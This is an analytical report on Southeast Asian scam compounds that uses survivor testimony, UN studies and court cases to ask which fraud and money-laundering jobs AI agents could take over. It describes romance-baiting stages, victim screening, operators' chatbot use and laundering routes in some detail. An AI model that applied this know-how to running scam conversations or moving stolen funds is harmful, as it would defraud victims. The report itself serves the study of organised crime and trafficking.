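# Southeast Asian Scam Compounds as Evidence on Which Fraud Jobs AI Agents Will Replace

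## What scam compounds are and what replacing their workers would mean

A scam compound is a guarded site where many people run online fraud and often live. Most compounds are in mainland Southeast Asia. The workers write to strangers abroad, win their confidence and persuade them to send money, usually into an investment that does not exist. Recruiters lured many of them with false job offers, and the compounds' operators hold them there by force. These workers are themselves victims of trafficking for forced criminality, the legal term for recruiting or holding people by deceit or force to make them commit crimes.

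Most of the work in scam compounds is typing. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text, can now do a good deal of it by writing replies, translating and following instructions, so the compounds are a useful place to look for evidence on which criminal jobs AI will take over.

### From casinos to compounds

*Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024), by a United States Institute of Peace (USIP) study group, defines a compound as one or more structures built for high-tech fraud and housing large numbers of people who work on scams. In *A Wicked Problem* (2026), an inquiry by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), survivors describe walled towns, some of over 500 acres, with supermarkets, restaurants, casinos and brothels. Other crews work from a hotel, a gated house or a single apartment. A large site can host several separate fraud "companies". *Love, Lies, and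 Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, most of them low-level scammers who had survived trafficking. It reports that a site's managers supply offices, food, beds and protection from the local authorities, while the companies have their own training and HR departments.

Casinos preceded scam compounds in Southeast Asia. From the 1990s, some governments in the region promoted loosely regulated casinos as economic development. The main customers were Chinese, because China bans gambling. Online casinos followed, and they needed many marketers to contact potential gamblers on social media and persuade them to open offshore accounts. USIP notes that some of these marketers already appealed to their clients' emotional needs. In romance baiting, also called "pig butchering", a scammer builds a friendship or romance online over weeks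 and then steers the victim into a fake investment. This type of fraud emerged in China, where the first reported cases date from 2018.

When COVID-19 spread, China closed its borders and called its travellers home, so the casinos lost their gamblers and much of their workforce. The operators turned to scams, looked for victims worldwide instead of mainly in China, and used trafficking networks to find new workers. From late 2020 they converted empty casinos in Phnom Penh and the Cambodian towns of Sihanoukville, Poipet and Bavet. The Myanmar coup of February 2021 removed a civilian government that had begun to act against the casino towns on the Thai border. In Laos, operators had similar freedom in the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone, an enclave with its own light regulation. Scam compounds also grew out of offshore gambling in the Philippines. OHCHR estimates that 74% of all compounds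 are in the Mekong region, based on satellite images and reports from the ground.

Syndicates of mostly Chinese origin run the industry, according to a July 2026 assessment by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) reported by Reuters (McPherson, 2026). The syndicates rely on local protection. In Myanmar, border guard forces under the military or its proxies hold the outer perimeter, and in Cambodia, members of the elite own many of the sites. Survivors told OHCHR that they saw police collect payments from managers and that managers knew of raids in advance. Gil, in *Deepfakes, voice cloning and weaponised AI*, described a logbook from the bosses' entertainment rooms in a raided Manila compound that listed politicians, municipal officials and police officers as guests.

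The workers are mostly men in their twenties and thirties, and investigators have identified people from at least 80 countries and territories in the compounds. Most came because someone deceived them about the job or its conditions. Some knew they would be scamming, and OHCHR heard that they too faced detention and beatings. Since Cambodia began its crackdown in 2025, recruiters appear to fill more of the jobs with people who apply of their own accord (Le, 2026, *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread*). Cambodia's government declared in August 2026 that no compounds remained, though Amnesty International had counted 86 in April (The Straits Times, 2026, *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says*).

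### How many workers, how much money

The usual estimate of the workforce, "at least 300,000", is less certain than its constant repetition suggests. OHCHR gave it in February 2026, citing two statements that use the phrase "hundreds of thousands" and the USIP study. USIP reached its total in 2024 by adding its own estimate of 85,000 for Laos to an OHCHR estimate of 220,000 for Myanmar and Cambodia. The OHCHR estimate dates from August 2023, when the office cited "credible sources" for at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia. Its spokesperson said at the time that the scale was difficult to estimate, according to UNOG Newsroom. UNODC added the caveat "if accurate" to the Cambodian number, which appears in The Diplomat's *UN Report Details Massive Scale of Southeast Asia’s ‘Scamdemic’* (2023).

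So the UN's 2026 figure comes largely from the UN's own figures for 2023, by way of an American institute. It may still be roughly right, and USIP thought it conservative, but it cannot reflect the raids, releases and relocations of the past two years. AsiaOne's *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026) also changes the wording to "as many as 300,000", which presents a minimum as a maximum.

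Estimates of what the compounds earn rely on the same headcount. For Cambodia, USIP multiplied 100,000 workers by an average take of $350 a day and 365 days, and got a little over $12.5 billion a year. It estimated $43.8 billion for the Mekong countries together, which it said it calculated the same way. But 300,000 workers at $350 a day would bring in about $38 billion a year, so the published total requires either $400 a day or more workers. More importantly, nobody can use these totals to work out how much one operator earns for a syndicate, because USIP assumed that amount to calculate them.

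UNODC's July 2026 assessment gives a newer and larger figure, but it measures something different. It estimates that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025 (Koroleva, 2026, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*). Longer extracts in The Eastleigh Voice's *UN warns South-East Asia's organised crime networks now global, tech‑driven* (2026) show that this is the total for "scam offences" in those countries, so it includes frauds committed outside compounds. It also leaves out victims elsewhere, such as the Americans who lost more than $10 billion to Southeast Asian schemes in 2024, by the estimate of the New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank. A week after the assessment was published, Shelton (2026), in *UN says online scam center trafficking is skyrocketing*, nevertheless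 attributed all of the upper figure to scam centres.

Growth in losses is also hard to judge. UNODC (2024) estimated 2023 losses at $18 billion to $37 billion, counting only East and Southeast Asia, and attributed a "high proportion" of them to Southeast Asian crime groups. Adding Australia and New Zealand can hardly explain most of a threefold rise, though better reporting might explain some of it. Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, a review from the UN's crime research institute, warns that such loss figures suffer from heavy under-reporting and inconsistent definitions.

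### One romance-baiting case

Gressel and colleagues divide romance baiting into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. The typical case below combines details from the accounts they collected.

A man gets a text message that seems meant for someone else. He replies that it is a wrong number, the sender apologises, and they start to chat. This stage is called the Hook. The sender is an operator, a low-level worker who chats with victims under a false identity. One survivor posed as a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, which the syndicate chose because most men would not ask much about it. Within a few conversations, the operator has to find out the man's age, job, city, family situation, daily routine and investing experience. The team then decides whether he is worth the time, and operators drop people with little money or persistent doubts. If he passes,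 the operator suggests moving to an encrypted app, away from the platform's fraud checks.

The Line takes weeks or months. The operator writes to the victim every day, remembers what he said, shares invented troubles and sends pictures. All of this follows a playbook of written scripts, personas and schedules. If the victim insists on a video call, a stand-in or someone using a face-swapping program joins a short one. The operator gradually brings up investing as something they are good at and would be happy to teach him.

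Once he trusts her, the operator must hand him over for the Sinker to a closer, a senior worker who specialises in extracting money. Operators doing the first two stages make up most of the staff (87% in the one division that the researchers mapped). The man puts a small sum into what looks like a cryptocurrency trading site. It shows a profit, and he can often withdraw some real money, which settles his doubts. The closer then presses him to invest more, and quickly. When he finally tries to take out his savings, the site demands a fee, freezes the account or reports a system error, and each time he is asked for another payment. The scam ends when he has nothing left or stops answering. Victims frequently lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

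Romance baiting is the best-documented scam run from the compounds, but OHCHR also lists fake gambling sites, impersonation and online extortion. The fake job offers used to recruit workers are also a fraud. Some investment scams don't involve befriending the victim. Gil describes an Australian couple, both with master's degrees, who lost over $2.5 million after clicking on an advertisement for a low-risk pension investment. They were persuaded by a man with a British accent who knew the right financial terms. Evidence about the work of romance baiting may not apply to a scam like this, which depends on a voice and some expertise rather than months of affection.

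### One operator's shift

Survivors told OHCHR that they worked 16 to 19 hours a day, sometimes through the night to suit victims in other time zones, and that managers enforced quotas with fines and beatings. An operator on a night shift might have thirty conversations open in Spanish, a language she does not speak.

When a scam worker pastes each incoming message into a chatbot, looks over the draft reply and sends it, that is augmentation, meaning AI makes her faster or better without replacing her. Gressel and colleagues found this routine in use by 2025.

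Substitution means that AI does a task that a worker used to do. It would start on her shift if the company used software to send the opening messages and answer the first replies, leaving her only the people who had shown some interest. Taking over the weeks of conversation that follow would require an AI agent rather than a chatbot. An AI agent is a language model combined with memory, tools and a schedule, so that it pursues a task over many steps without a person directing each one. It could store what a man wrote on Tuesday about his daughter's exam and ask about it on Friday without anyone prompting it.

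Displacement is a fall in the number of people in a job because of substitution. A company with 200 operators might keep 120. It might equally keep all 200 and point them at several times as many victims, in which case software has taken over a task and nobody's job has gone. Headcount can also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, a police raid being the obvious one. (Crime researchers use "displacement" for gangs that move to another country under pressure, which is a separate matter.)

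### What a list of jobs can and cannot predict

UNODC expects criminal groups to adopt AI agents that find victims and conduct the conversations with less human direction. Lucente points out that there is not yet systematic evidence on how widely criminals use such tools or how much they gain from them, and that striking individual cases shape policy instead. The compounds offer another source of evidence, which can help show which tasks now done by people an AI agent could take over at a quality and cost a syndicate would accept, and which jobs would then need fewer people.

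Scam compounds are good evidence of what work a large fraud requires because syndicates pay to have that work done. A syndicate has to recruit, transport, house, feed and guard each operator, and bribe officials. A boss who pays for hundreds of people to do the same job has presumably not found a way to do without them. Enough people have got out of the compounds to describe the jobs. An analyst working without their accounts could easily forget the tedious screening for wealth, or include steps that no criminal bothers with.

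A forecast based on that list is less certain, partly because each job combines several tasks. While the operator types, she is also judging whether the man has money, noticing when he grows suspicious and arranging the stand-in for the video call. An agent that could do most of this would still need someone for the rest, though perhaps one person could cover many more conversations. Syndicates also make money from captives in ways unrelated to chatting. OHCHR heard of syndicates selling workers to one another, demanding ransoms (one victim was asked for $30,000) and using workers' bank accounts to move stolen funds. A syndicate that automated the conversations would still have some reason to hold people.

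Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than access to commercial models, and that this was the main barrier to automation. Those interviews took place in late 2024 and 2025, while model prices were falling, so models may now be the cheaper option. Even if they are, the researchers acknowledge that syndicates might keep a system that already makes them rich. However, syndicates would have one reason to switch, because software doesn't need dormitories that police can find.

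The main difficulty is that a new method of fraud need not divide work the way the compounds do. Compounds took their form because casinos stood empty and their owners already knew how to run rooms full of people befriending strangers online. Without those circumstances, scammers organise differently. Vietnamese police charged 89 people in October 2026 over romance scams run from a rented hotel with equipment brought from Cambodia, and the investigator Ngo Minh Hieu told Le that a 15-person operation in Vietnam now costs less than $4,000 to start, because every step is for sale as a service. UNODC also recorded a 42% rise in 2025 in incidents of "malvertising", which spreads malicious software through ordinary advertising networks and doesn't require anyone to befriend the victims.

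If an AI agent can do the operator's tasks on this list, the existing fraud could run with fewer operators, whether or not any syndicate chooses to do that. Finding a task that agents can't do is only limited reassurance, because a fraud designed around agents might not need that task.

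## What survivors and insiders say about who does what

Almost everything outsiders know about the division of labour in scam compounds comes from people who worked there. Besides operators and closers, these former workers describe many colleagues who never dealt with victims because their job was to hire, supervise, guard or punish the operators.

### Where the testimony comes from

Gressel and colleagues carried out the largest of the interview studies, speaking to 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers and 30 held higher positions as team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers or AI specialists. The researchers found them through NGOs, survivor networks and their own field contacts, and included only people who had reached safety and were stable enough to talk. They also interviewed five scam victims from a Chinese peer-support group.

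The researchers recorded none of the conversations, to keep the insiders safe. They took notes during and straight after each one, using interpreters where necessary, and then sorted the notes by theme. Two of them did this separately for a shared subset of the interviews, and their agreement came to 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts the agreement expected by chance. (If two coders would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.82 means that they agreed 91% of the time.) So the coders read the notes in much the same way, but without recordings nobody can check whether the notes are faithful to what people said.

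The paper also contains two small contradictions. The interviews run to 2025 in the main text but end in 2024 in the appendix. The researchers also write at one point that all 145 insiders stressed the handover of scam victims to senior staff, while their appendix puts the number at 127. The lower number is safer to use, and it is still high given that the smugglers and launderers in the sample had no particular reason to mention the handover.

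OHCHR worked with fewer people and asked them mainly about their treatment. Between July and September 2025, its staff remotely interviewed 19 survivors, 17 of whom had entered a compound in 2023 or later. They also used 15 written statements, the published testimony of 30 more survivors, and interviews with 14 officials, academics and rescuers. *The Business of Exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), examines the payments. In the first half of 2024, its 14 researchers spoke to people including some who had worked for scam centres and laundering companies. UNODC's *Transnational Organized Crime and the Convergence of Cyber-Enabled Fraud, Underground Banking* (2024) relies more on police forces. Its diagram of the hierarchy is based on Davy's brief *Casinos, cyber fraud and trafficking in persons for forced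 criminality* (2023), which drew on interviews with practitioners and policymakers.

The four accounts all describe a pyramid with scammers at the bottom, companies that imitate legitimate firms and even have HR departments, and the use of scripts, quotas and violence. But the accounts are not fully independent. OHCHR took part of its material from other organisations and the press, and the NGOs that help survivors may well have introduced the same people to several interviewers. Because the survivors are anonymous, nobody can tell how many appear in more than one account.

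Physical evidence is a better check. UNODC reports that Philippine police raiding a company in Pasay City in August 2023 found scripts for romance scams and devices for sending texts in bulk. In another raid that October, officers met workers with visible injuries and found tasers, baseball bats and blood-stained handcuffs. Messages written at the time are also valuable because they don't depend on memory. The Online Journalism Awards' *He leaked the secrets of a Southeast Asian scam compound* reports that a worker known as Red Bull recorded 100 minutes of his compound's internal WhatsApp conversations and leaked them to WIRED. The magazine turned them into 4,000 pages of chat logs between workers and bosses. Few outsiders have had comparable records, but these cover only one compound.

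### The jobs in a scam company

The table lists the tasks these sources describe. Its last column shows whether each job helps deceive the scam victim or exists because a company has to find operators and keep them working.

| Task | Who does it | Described by | What the job is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying phone numbers and identities | The boss, from data brokers | Gressel and colleagues | Deceiving the victim |
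| Opening accounts, sending first messages | Operators | Gressel and colleagues; UNODC | Deceiving the victim |
| Filtering targets | Operators collect the facts, the team decides | Gressel and colleagues | Saving operators' time |
| Scripting and training | Senior staff refine the playbooks; newcomers take a course | Gressel and colleagues | Both |
| Building trust | Operators, with pictures from a materials team | Gressel and colleagues | Deceiving the victim |
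| Appearing on video calls | Stand-ins, or operators using face-swapping software | Gressel and colleagues | Deceiving the victim |
| Closing | Senior staff | Gressel and colleagues; UNODC | Deceiving the victim |
| Leading teams | Team leaders, under managers | Gressel and colleagues; UNODC | Mostly keeping operators at work |
| Personnel | HR departments | OHCHR; UNODC | Keeping operators at work |
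| Recruitment | Outside brokers, and workers themselves | OHCHR; Amerhauser and Thill | Finding operators |
| Guarding and punishment | Landlords' guards, armed groups, the company's own staff | OHCHR; Amerhauser and Thill | Keeping operators in, and outsiders out |

New operators start with the first stage of the fraud. One insider told Gressel and colleagues about a company of around 100 people in teams of 12, where everyone who finished training joined the "customer attracting" team and sent scripted messages. Machines already did part of this work. When Philippine police raided a company in Las Piñas in 2023, they found more than 2,700 workers, equipment for bulk messaging, and over 100,000 unregistered SIM cards, roughly 37 per person. The worker count includes everyone on the site, some of whom may have worked in online gambling.

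Operators drop unpromising people to save labour, because the Line takes weeks of their time. The deception itself does not require this filtering. A company whose software held the conversations could presumably keep many of the people it now drops, and an AI agent would then change whom the fraud reaches as well as who types.

It is harder to say how much skill the Line requires. A Malaysian survivor from Myawaddy, in Myanmar, recalled that operators "just had to copy and paste" scripts. But the same survivor described extensive training in giving targets "emotional value", and lessons on the Enneagram, a popular system of personality types. This suggests that pasting was not enough. Still, the training is standard and quick, and people with no experience can start after it. Recruiters test for modest skills. Applicants told OHCHR that they had to take typing tests or send videos of their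 spoken English. Of the 19 survivors OHCHR surveyed, 58% held a graduate degree, though one expert said that many others "don't even know how to use a phone".

Companies also divide operators by language. In UN News' *Crushing the scam farms*, Benedikt Hofmann of UNODC described a Philippine compound raided in March 2024 with some 700 people inside. Vietnamese workers in one building targeted Vietnam, and Chinese speakers in another targeted China. Hofmann predicted that a well-programmed application would do the work of a thousand people texting. He made this informed guess before most of the insider interviews on AI, in which all 34 people asked said they used it at work.

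The company owns each false identity, and any suitable worker can use it. One all-male team posing as soldiers shared a single persona and used one laptop with face-swapping software for video calls. If an operator claimed to be on a beach holiday, the materials team supplied a beach photograph. Workers already pass these relationships to one another without the victim noticing, so software could take them over in the same way.

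Some companies hire specialists for the video calls. According to Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal*, these "AI models" are real people with good social skills. Software alters their faces to match the persona. Compounds advertise the job, and many people seem willing to take it, so these workers don't fit the usual picture of deceived recruits and probably have some bargaining power.

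Team leaders watch the operators, answer their questions and report those who misbehave to what one insider called a "punishment team". Operators can become team leaders, and the supervisors above them could come and go freely. UNODC describes finance departments further up that handle payments and commissions, and property managers who lease out the offices and provide security. The owners and their local protectors stay out of sight, and investigators often can't identify them. People from nearby towns do the cooking and cleaning, and many of them know what the business is.

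### The 87% figure

Gressel and colleagues got their most quoted number, the 87% of staff who do the Hook and Line (first contact and trust building), by mapping one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. Trafficking survivors sketched the floor plans, and HR personnel confirmed the staffing data. About 261 people did the Hook and Line, and the other 39 or so did closing, management, money laundering and technical work.

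Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers apply the same percentage to larger groups. They write that low-level labour makes up 87% "of the compound", then that about 87% of "the workforce" handles these conversations. In the abstract, they describe 87% of "scam labor" as "readily susceptible to automation". They give no staffing count for a second division to support this. Divisions run particular scams, and one that specialised in fake gambling sites or impersonation might need a different mix of people.

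Even within one compound, the operators' share depends on who is counted. The landlord's guards, the cooks and the cleaners work for the whole site and probably don't appear in a division's staffing data. If there were 30 such people for every 300 in a division, the operators' share would fall from 87% to 79%. If this division also had teams of about 12, like the smaller company the insider described, it would need about 22 leaders for 261 operators, leaving only about 17 people for everything else. That is possible, but the researchers may instead have counted leaders among the 87%, in which case some of that share is supervision rather than conversation.

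The figure is based on headcount, and one based on hours might differ. If operators worked 16 hours a day and the 39 senior people worked 10, the operators' share of the hours would be about 91%, so the headcount may understate how much labour goes into the conversations. Revenue can't be divided this way, because an operator's weeks of chat earn almost nothing until someone closes, and a closer has nobody to work on without the operator.

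The interviews support the looser claim that most people in a large romance-baiting company are operators. UNODC's pyramid is consistent with this, as is any company organised in teams of 12 with one leader each. But multiplying 87% by the UN's estimate of 300,000 workers does not show that AI could replace 261,000 of them, because the headcount is old and uncertain, the percentage comes from a single division, and neither figure measures whether software can do the job.

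### Why companies keep people on closing

Insiders gave Gressel and colleagues several reasons why senior staff handle the Sinker. The stage is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of grooming. Closers must improvise, read the victim's mood and answer resistance at once. Senior staff also manage the fake trading platform, the invented transactions and the laundering, which insiders thought too critical to automate. The researchers expect people to keep doing the closing even after software takes over much of the Hook and Line.

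Most of these are reasons not to give the work to a novice. They show that syndicates care about skill at this stage, but no interviewee seems to have compared a good closer with a good AI agent. Few of the witnesses had direct experience of the job. One former operator said that "my manager took over the account" once a scam victim agreed to invest. Another passed relationships to a different team as soon as they felt stable, and did not know how that team got the money. The researchers do not describe any of their senior interviewees as a closer, although some of the managers may have done the job.

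The stages may also be less distinct than the staffing division suggests. One scam victim told the researchers about refusing several times to invest. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for any discomfort, and suggested that the victim help manage his own account instead. The scammer was improvising in response to resistance, before any large payment. The victim could not know whether an operator or a closer wrote those messages. If operators routinely improvise like this, the Line already includes some of the work that insiders consider too delicate for machines.

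The handover may also be a way to control workers, though the insiders did not give this reason. An operator who saw how deposits arrived could try to divert them or tell the police where they went. OHCHR heard that compounds strictly limited contact between departments and access to other floors. A company would have less need for such precautions if software did the work.

Compounds also have an economic reason to replace operators before closers, even if an AI agent could close well. In the Myanmar division, 39 people did everything except the Hook and Line, so replacing the closers among them would save a few salaries and put all the income at risk. Replacing operators would affect 261 jobs, and the company loses little if an agent sends a stranger a clumsy message.

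### What the coercion is for

Workers often arrive already in debt for travel costs and payments to recruiters. Amerhauser and Thill report that companies then add charges for beds, food and missed quotas. One worker was paying an entire monthly salary of $600 towards the debt while working 70 hours a week. An insider in the Gressel interviews was billed for "breathing seaside air". Contracts in some Myanmar compounds set a penalty of $1,500 to $22,000 for leaving. Most of the survivors OHCHR interviewed received some wages, but none received the full salary the recruiter had promised.

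Workers who miss their fraud quotas are fined, which adds to their debt. Some companies set a number of people to contact each day, and others set a monthly sum to steal. A Bangladeshi survivor had to sign an 18-month contract to make $200,000 for the company, which is about $365 a day, close to USIP's assumed $350. A Thai survivor's managers demanded $9,500 a day, 26 times the Bangladeshi survivor's target. Targets that far apart are weak evidence of what an operator brings in, but they ensure that many people fail.

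Survivors described morning assemblies where managers had low-performing teams tortured in front of the others. People who missed monthly targets spent hours in water containers, which workers called "water prisons", and people who broke the rules spent days locked in dark rooms. A Bangladeshi man said managers ordered him to beat other workers. Some people died trying to escape over balconies and roofs. Managers took passports and phones and warned that anyone who got out would face arrest, as many survivors did.

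Amerhauser and Thill put the resale price of a worker at $1,000 to $15,000 in Cambodia, depending on the worker's skills and how badly companies need staff, and at up to $10,000 in Myanmar. Ransoms range from $3,000 to $100,000. One family paid a broker the equivalent of $85,300 in cash for their son, and other families paid but got nobody back.

Coercion does not itself advance the fraud, since locking an operator's passport in a manager's safe does not change how much a victim trusts the operator's messages. Compounds use coercion to get long hours from people who would otherwise leave, and much of their staff is there to apply it. A company pays for guards, a punishment team, brokers and a good part of its team leaders' time because it has operators. If it needed fewer operators, it would need fewer people to hold them. The need to hold operators also explains why the violence falls mainly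 on the lowest-ranking workers, while managers receive higher pay and a share of the proceeds.

Companies also detained and beat workers who had come willingly, and OHCHR found that they sometimes refused to let people go after they had served their contracts. This suggests that coercion did more than make reluctant people commit fraud. One man from Myanmar, who was in hiding after joining a civil disobedience movement, knew what the job was when he accepted work in the compound town of Shwe Kokko, but he saw no other option. Under international law, a person who consents in this way can still be a trafficking victim if recruiters or employers used deception, force or abuse of power.

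The argument still holds, but it needs changing. A person can be willing to scam but unwilling to stay once the pay does not arrive and the shifts last 16 hours. A company that lets an operator leave also loses the recruitment fee, the training and perhaps some unfinished conversations with targets, and it releases a witness. So companies use coercion to keep people who would otherwise leave because of the pay and conditions, whatever they thought about fraud when they arrived.

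Amerhauser and Thill found that some operations keep their workers partly through pay and perks. Base wages of $300 to $700 a month attract some people in the region, and companies add commissions, phones and watches, or nights in bars and brothels where the women are often trafficking victims themselves. According to GI-TOC's *Compound crime* (2025), syndicates first moved existing staff over from online gambling and then forcibly recruited tens of thousands more. The applicants for video-call jobs and the small Vietnamese crews of 2026 also suggest that romance baiting can run on hired staff, without captivity.

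A stronger objection is that captives bring in money apart from the scam work they do. Amerhauser and Thill think fraud is probably the largest source of income, but they know of no estimate for what syndicates earn from trafficking itself. If an operator brings in $350 a day, as USIP assumes, a $15,000 resale would equal about six weeks of work, and the largest ransoms would equal nine months. Resale prices should fall as other companies want fewer operators, but a ransom depends only on what a family can raise. A syndicate that had automated its conversations could therefore still kidnap people for ransom or use their bank accounts, though it would hardly need to hold hundreds of them at computers.

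### What survivors could not see

Low-level workers know the bottom of the hierarchy well but the rest by rumour, because their companies kept departments apart and the owners rarely appeared. Survivors can explain how an operator filters a target, but they are poor sources on how much the company earned, what software cost or why a manager preferred one method to another. The claim that trafficked labour was cheaper than AI depends on knowing such costs, and the researchers attribute it to "insiders" without saying whether those insiders were managers who saw the accounts.

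The sample is also skewed towards people who received help. UN News (2026) reports that the International Organization for Migration, a UN agency, assisted just over 3,500 people whom syndicates had forced into crime in South-East Asia between 2022 and 2025. That is just over 1% of the usual estimate of 300,000 workers, and the true share must be smaller because the workforce turned over during those years. Researchers who go through NGOs will mostly meet people who wanted to leave and managed it. They will rarely meet workers who earned commissions and stayed, and they cannot interview those who died.

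Survivors also have reason to be careful about what they admit, because police in several countries have treated returning workers as suspects. Thai NGOs told OHCHR that the authorities arrested 34 people after their release and that some spent years in detention. Survivors are safer saying that they never agreed to anything, so their accounts of consent are less dependable than their accounts of the work, which they have less reason to change. Police found physical evidence of the violence, so this is no reason to doubt it.

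Testimony about scam compounds also goes out of date quickly, because survivors have to get out, reach safety and recover enough to talk, and publication takes another year or so. Amerhauser and Thill's research dates from early 2024. OHCHR's interviewees entered compounds as early as 2021, and the newest interviews in the Gressel study are from 2025. Since then, raids have broken up many large sites. "They were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped," the UNODC analyst Seong Jae Shin said, as Fortune (2026) reported, because the crews moved to other parts of the world or carried on at a smaller scale. A dozen people in a rented apartment don't need an HR department or a punishment team, and the same person may well build the victim's trust and take the money. The task map comes mostly from the large compounds of 2022 to 2025, so it may fit these smaller crews badly.

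## What court cases and money tracing show about laundering and bought-in services

Former operators can describe a fraud up to the moment the victim agrees to pay, but few know where the money goes next. The best evidence of that comes from investigators who trace cryptocurrency and from officials who bring charges or impose sanctions. Tracing works because each cryptocurrency payment is permanently recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows which address paid which but not who owns the addresses. Analysts infer the owners from patterns, such as many deposit addresses emptying into one central wallet.

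Laundering takes a great deal of labour, and people outside the compounds do most of it.

### Where a victim's payment goes

Amerhauser and Thill found that laundering work starts before the victim pays. The scam company tells a gateway company, a broker between scammers and launderers, which country the money will come from and how much to expect. The gateway company posts this as an order on Telegram. A "motorcade", the trade's name for a team that moves money through many bank and crypto accounts, takes the job. The gateway company vets the team and passes its account details to the scam company, which gives them to the victim. Gateway companies seldom handle the money. UNODC describes hundreds of employees matching orders in spare hotel rooms turned into offices above casinos.

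Some victims then transfer money by bank to a shell company or a money mule, a person whose account launderers use to move stolen money. Others, coached by the scammer, buy cryptocurrency on a legitimate exchange and send it to the address they were given. The victim's bank usually processes the payment without knowing what it is for.

The motorcade splits the money, moves it through accounts in several countries and recombines it. Often another motorcade repeats the process. The money becomes cryptocurrency early on, typically Tether, a stablecoin designed to stay worth one dollar.

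Someone eventually has to turn Tether into money that landlords and car dealers accept. Over-the-counter dealers, who buy and sell crypto directly with customers, do much of this. Some are underground bankers, who take in funds in one country while a partner pays out the same value in another from money already there, so nothing has to cross a border. Like the compounds, this method grew out of gambling. UNODC traces it to casino junkets, agents who lent money to Chinese gamblers facing limits on what they could take abroad and who relied on organised crime to collect the debts.

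Little of the money seems to return to the compounds. Experts told Amerhauser and Thill that syndicates need to bring in only enough to cover their costs, and that most of the proceeds probably stay offshore. Some of the money returns as cash. Thai police stopped $2.17 million on its way to Myawaddy.

A Singapore case is good evidence of how syndicates turn money into property, but weaker evidence that this particular money came from scam victims. Police arrested ten people in August 2023, and the authorities seized or froze about S$3 billion (US$2.3 billion) in cash, property, cars and other assets, including more than 250 luxury handbags. The defendants had given banks and officials forged contracts and accounts, and at least one had exchanged Tether for cash that he kept at his home. All ten pleaded guilty. However, UNODC notes that the charges mostly concerned illegal online gambling,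 and Amerhauser and Thill report only alleged links between several defendants and scam compounds or their owners.

Only the closer and the company's finance staff need to be inside the compound for this work, though there are exceptions. One unlicensed exchange had branches in and around suspected compounds, including at a park in Myawaddy from which many trafficked workers were rescued. Syndicates have also forced captive workers to open bank accounts and register front companies.

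### Which tasks need software, a name or trust

| Task | Who does it | Where | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching scam companies with launderers | Gateway companies | Outside, often in casino buildings | Trust, plus a lot of messaging |
| Opening accounts and registering companies | Money mules and paid nominees | Mostly outside; sometimes captive workers | A legal identity |
| Splitting and routing transfers | Motorcades | Outside | Software |
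| Exchanging crypto for cash | Dealers, exchanges, casinos | Mostly outside; some branches in compounds | Cash and a legal identity |
| Holding deposits and settling disputes | Gateway companies and guarantee marketplaces | Outside | Trust |
| Buying property and luxury goods | Syndicate members and their companies | Cities such as Singapore and Dubai | A legal identity |

Prosecutions give some idea of how many identities laundering uses. Japanese police broke up the Rivaton Group, which had at least 40 staff and is alleged to have passed $487 million through more than 4,000 accounts in the names of over 500 front companies. In New York, two people allegedly managed a network of more than a dozen others who opened 140 accounts for about 45 shell companies and laundered at least $43 million in scam proceeds, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Two Key Members of Chinese Money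 Laundering Network Charged*. Both cases work out at a little under $1 million per company, which may be a coincidence. The staffing was very different, with about 100 accounts for each member of staff at Rivaton and about ten in the New York network. Better organisation or software can evidently let each person handle many more accounts, but launderers still need the companies.

Individuals' accounts carry much less money. Zhao Dong, a Chinese crypto trader who pleaded guilty to laundering $480 million, belonged to a group that recruited more than 100,000 people to lend their personal payment accounts. According to UNODC, the group's platform processed $449 million in a single month of 2020, an average of about $4,500 per person if everyone took part that month. The group served gambling sites as well as scams, but it recruited a third as many people as the usual estimate for the entire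 compound workforce. Most of them presumably spent only a few minutes a day on it.

Launderers sometimes need the account holder present, as well as an account in that person's name. Vietnamese police found a group that had bought hundreds of bank accounts and company registrations from residents of one border district, then driven the account holders into Cambodia to make the transfers. The group traded more than $1.1 billion in Tether in about six months. The banks' checks presumably required the holders to be there, since sending their passwords would have been easier.

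People who lend their names to launder money can charge a lot. UNODC has seen launderers at the "front of the car", who receive stolen money first and run the greatest risk, advertise commissions of 20% to 40%. If an operator brings in $350 a day, as USIP assumed, a 20% commission costs the syndicate $70 a day, or $2,100 over 30 days. That is three times the highest base wage that Amerhauser and Thill recorded for compound workers. These are asking prices, and the syndicate may not need a front car when a victim pays in cryptocurrency, so the average commission must be lower. Yet even a 10% commission would exceed the wage. Operators cost more than their wages because they must be fed and guarded, but an AI agent that took over their conversations would not reduce the laundering bill.

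The gateway companies' clerks are more exposed to replacement because they match buyers with sellers by message all day, which is much closer to an operator's work than to a mule's. An agent could probably post the orders and chase late payments. It would have more trouble supplying the reputation and cash reserves that persuade a scam company to use that gateway.

### Has cryptocurrency already automated laundering?

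Software already does most of the work in the middle of the laundering chain. Smart contracts, programs that carry out a transaction when set conditions are met, can swap one cryptocurrency for another or mix many customers' funds without a clerk. They did so before usable AI agents existed, so agents have little left to replace there.

At the start of the chain, by contrast, most victims have ordinary money, which leaves through a bank or an exchange that is supposed to check its customers. At the end, turning the proceeds back into ordinary money takes another exchange, a dealer or a casino. Even in between, the company that issues a stablecoin can freeze it. In November 2023, during a US investigation, Tether froze $225 million linked to a Southeast Asian fraud syndicate, although UNODC judges that criminal use of stablecoins still far exceeds such seizures.

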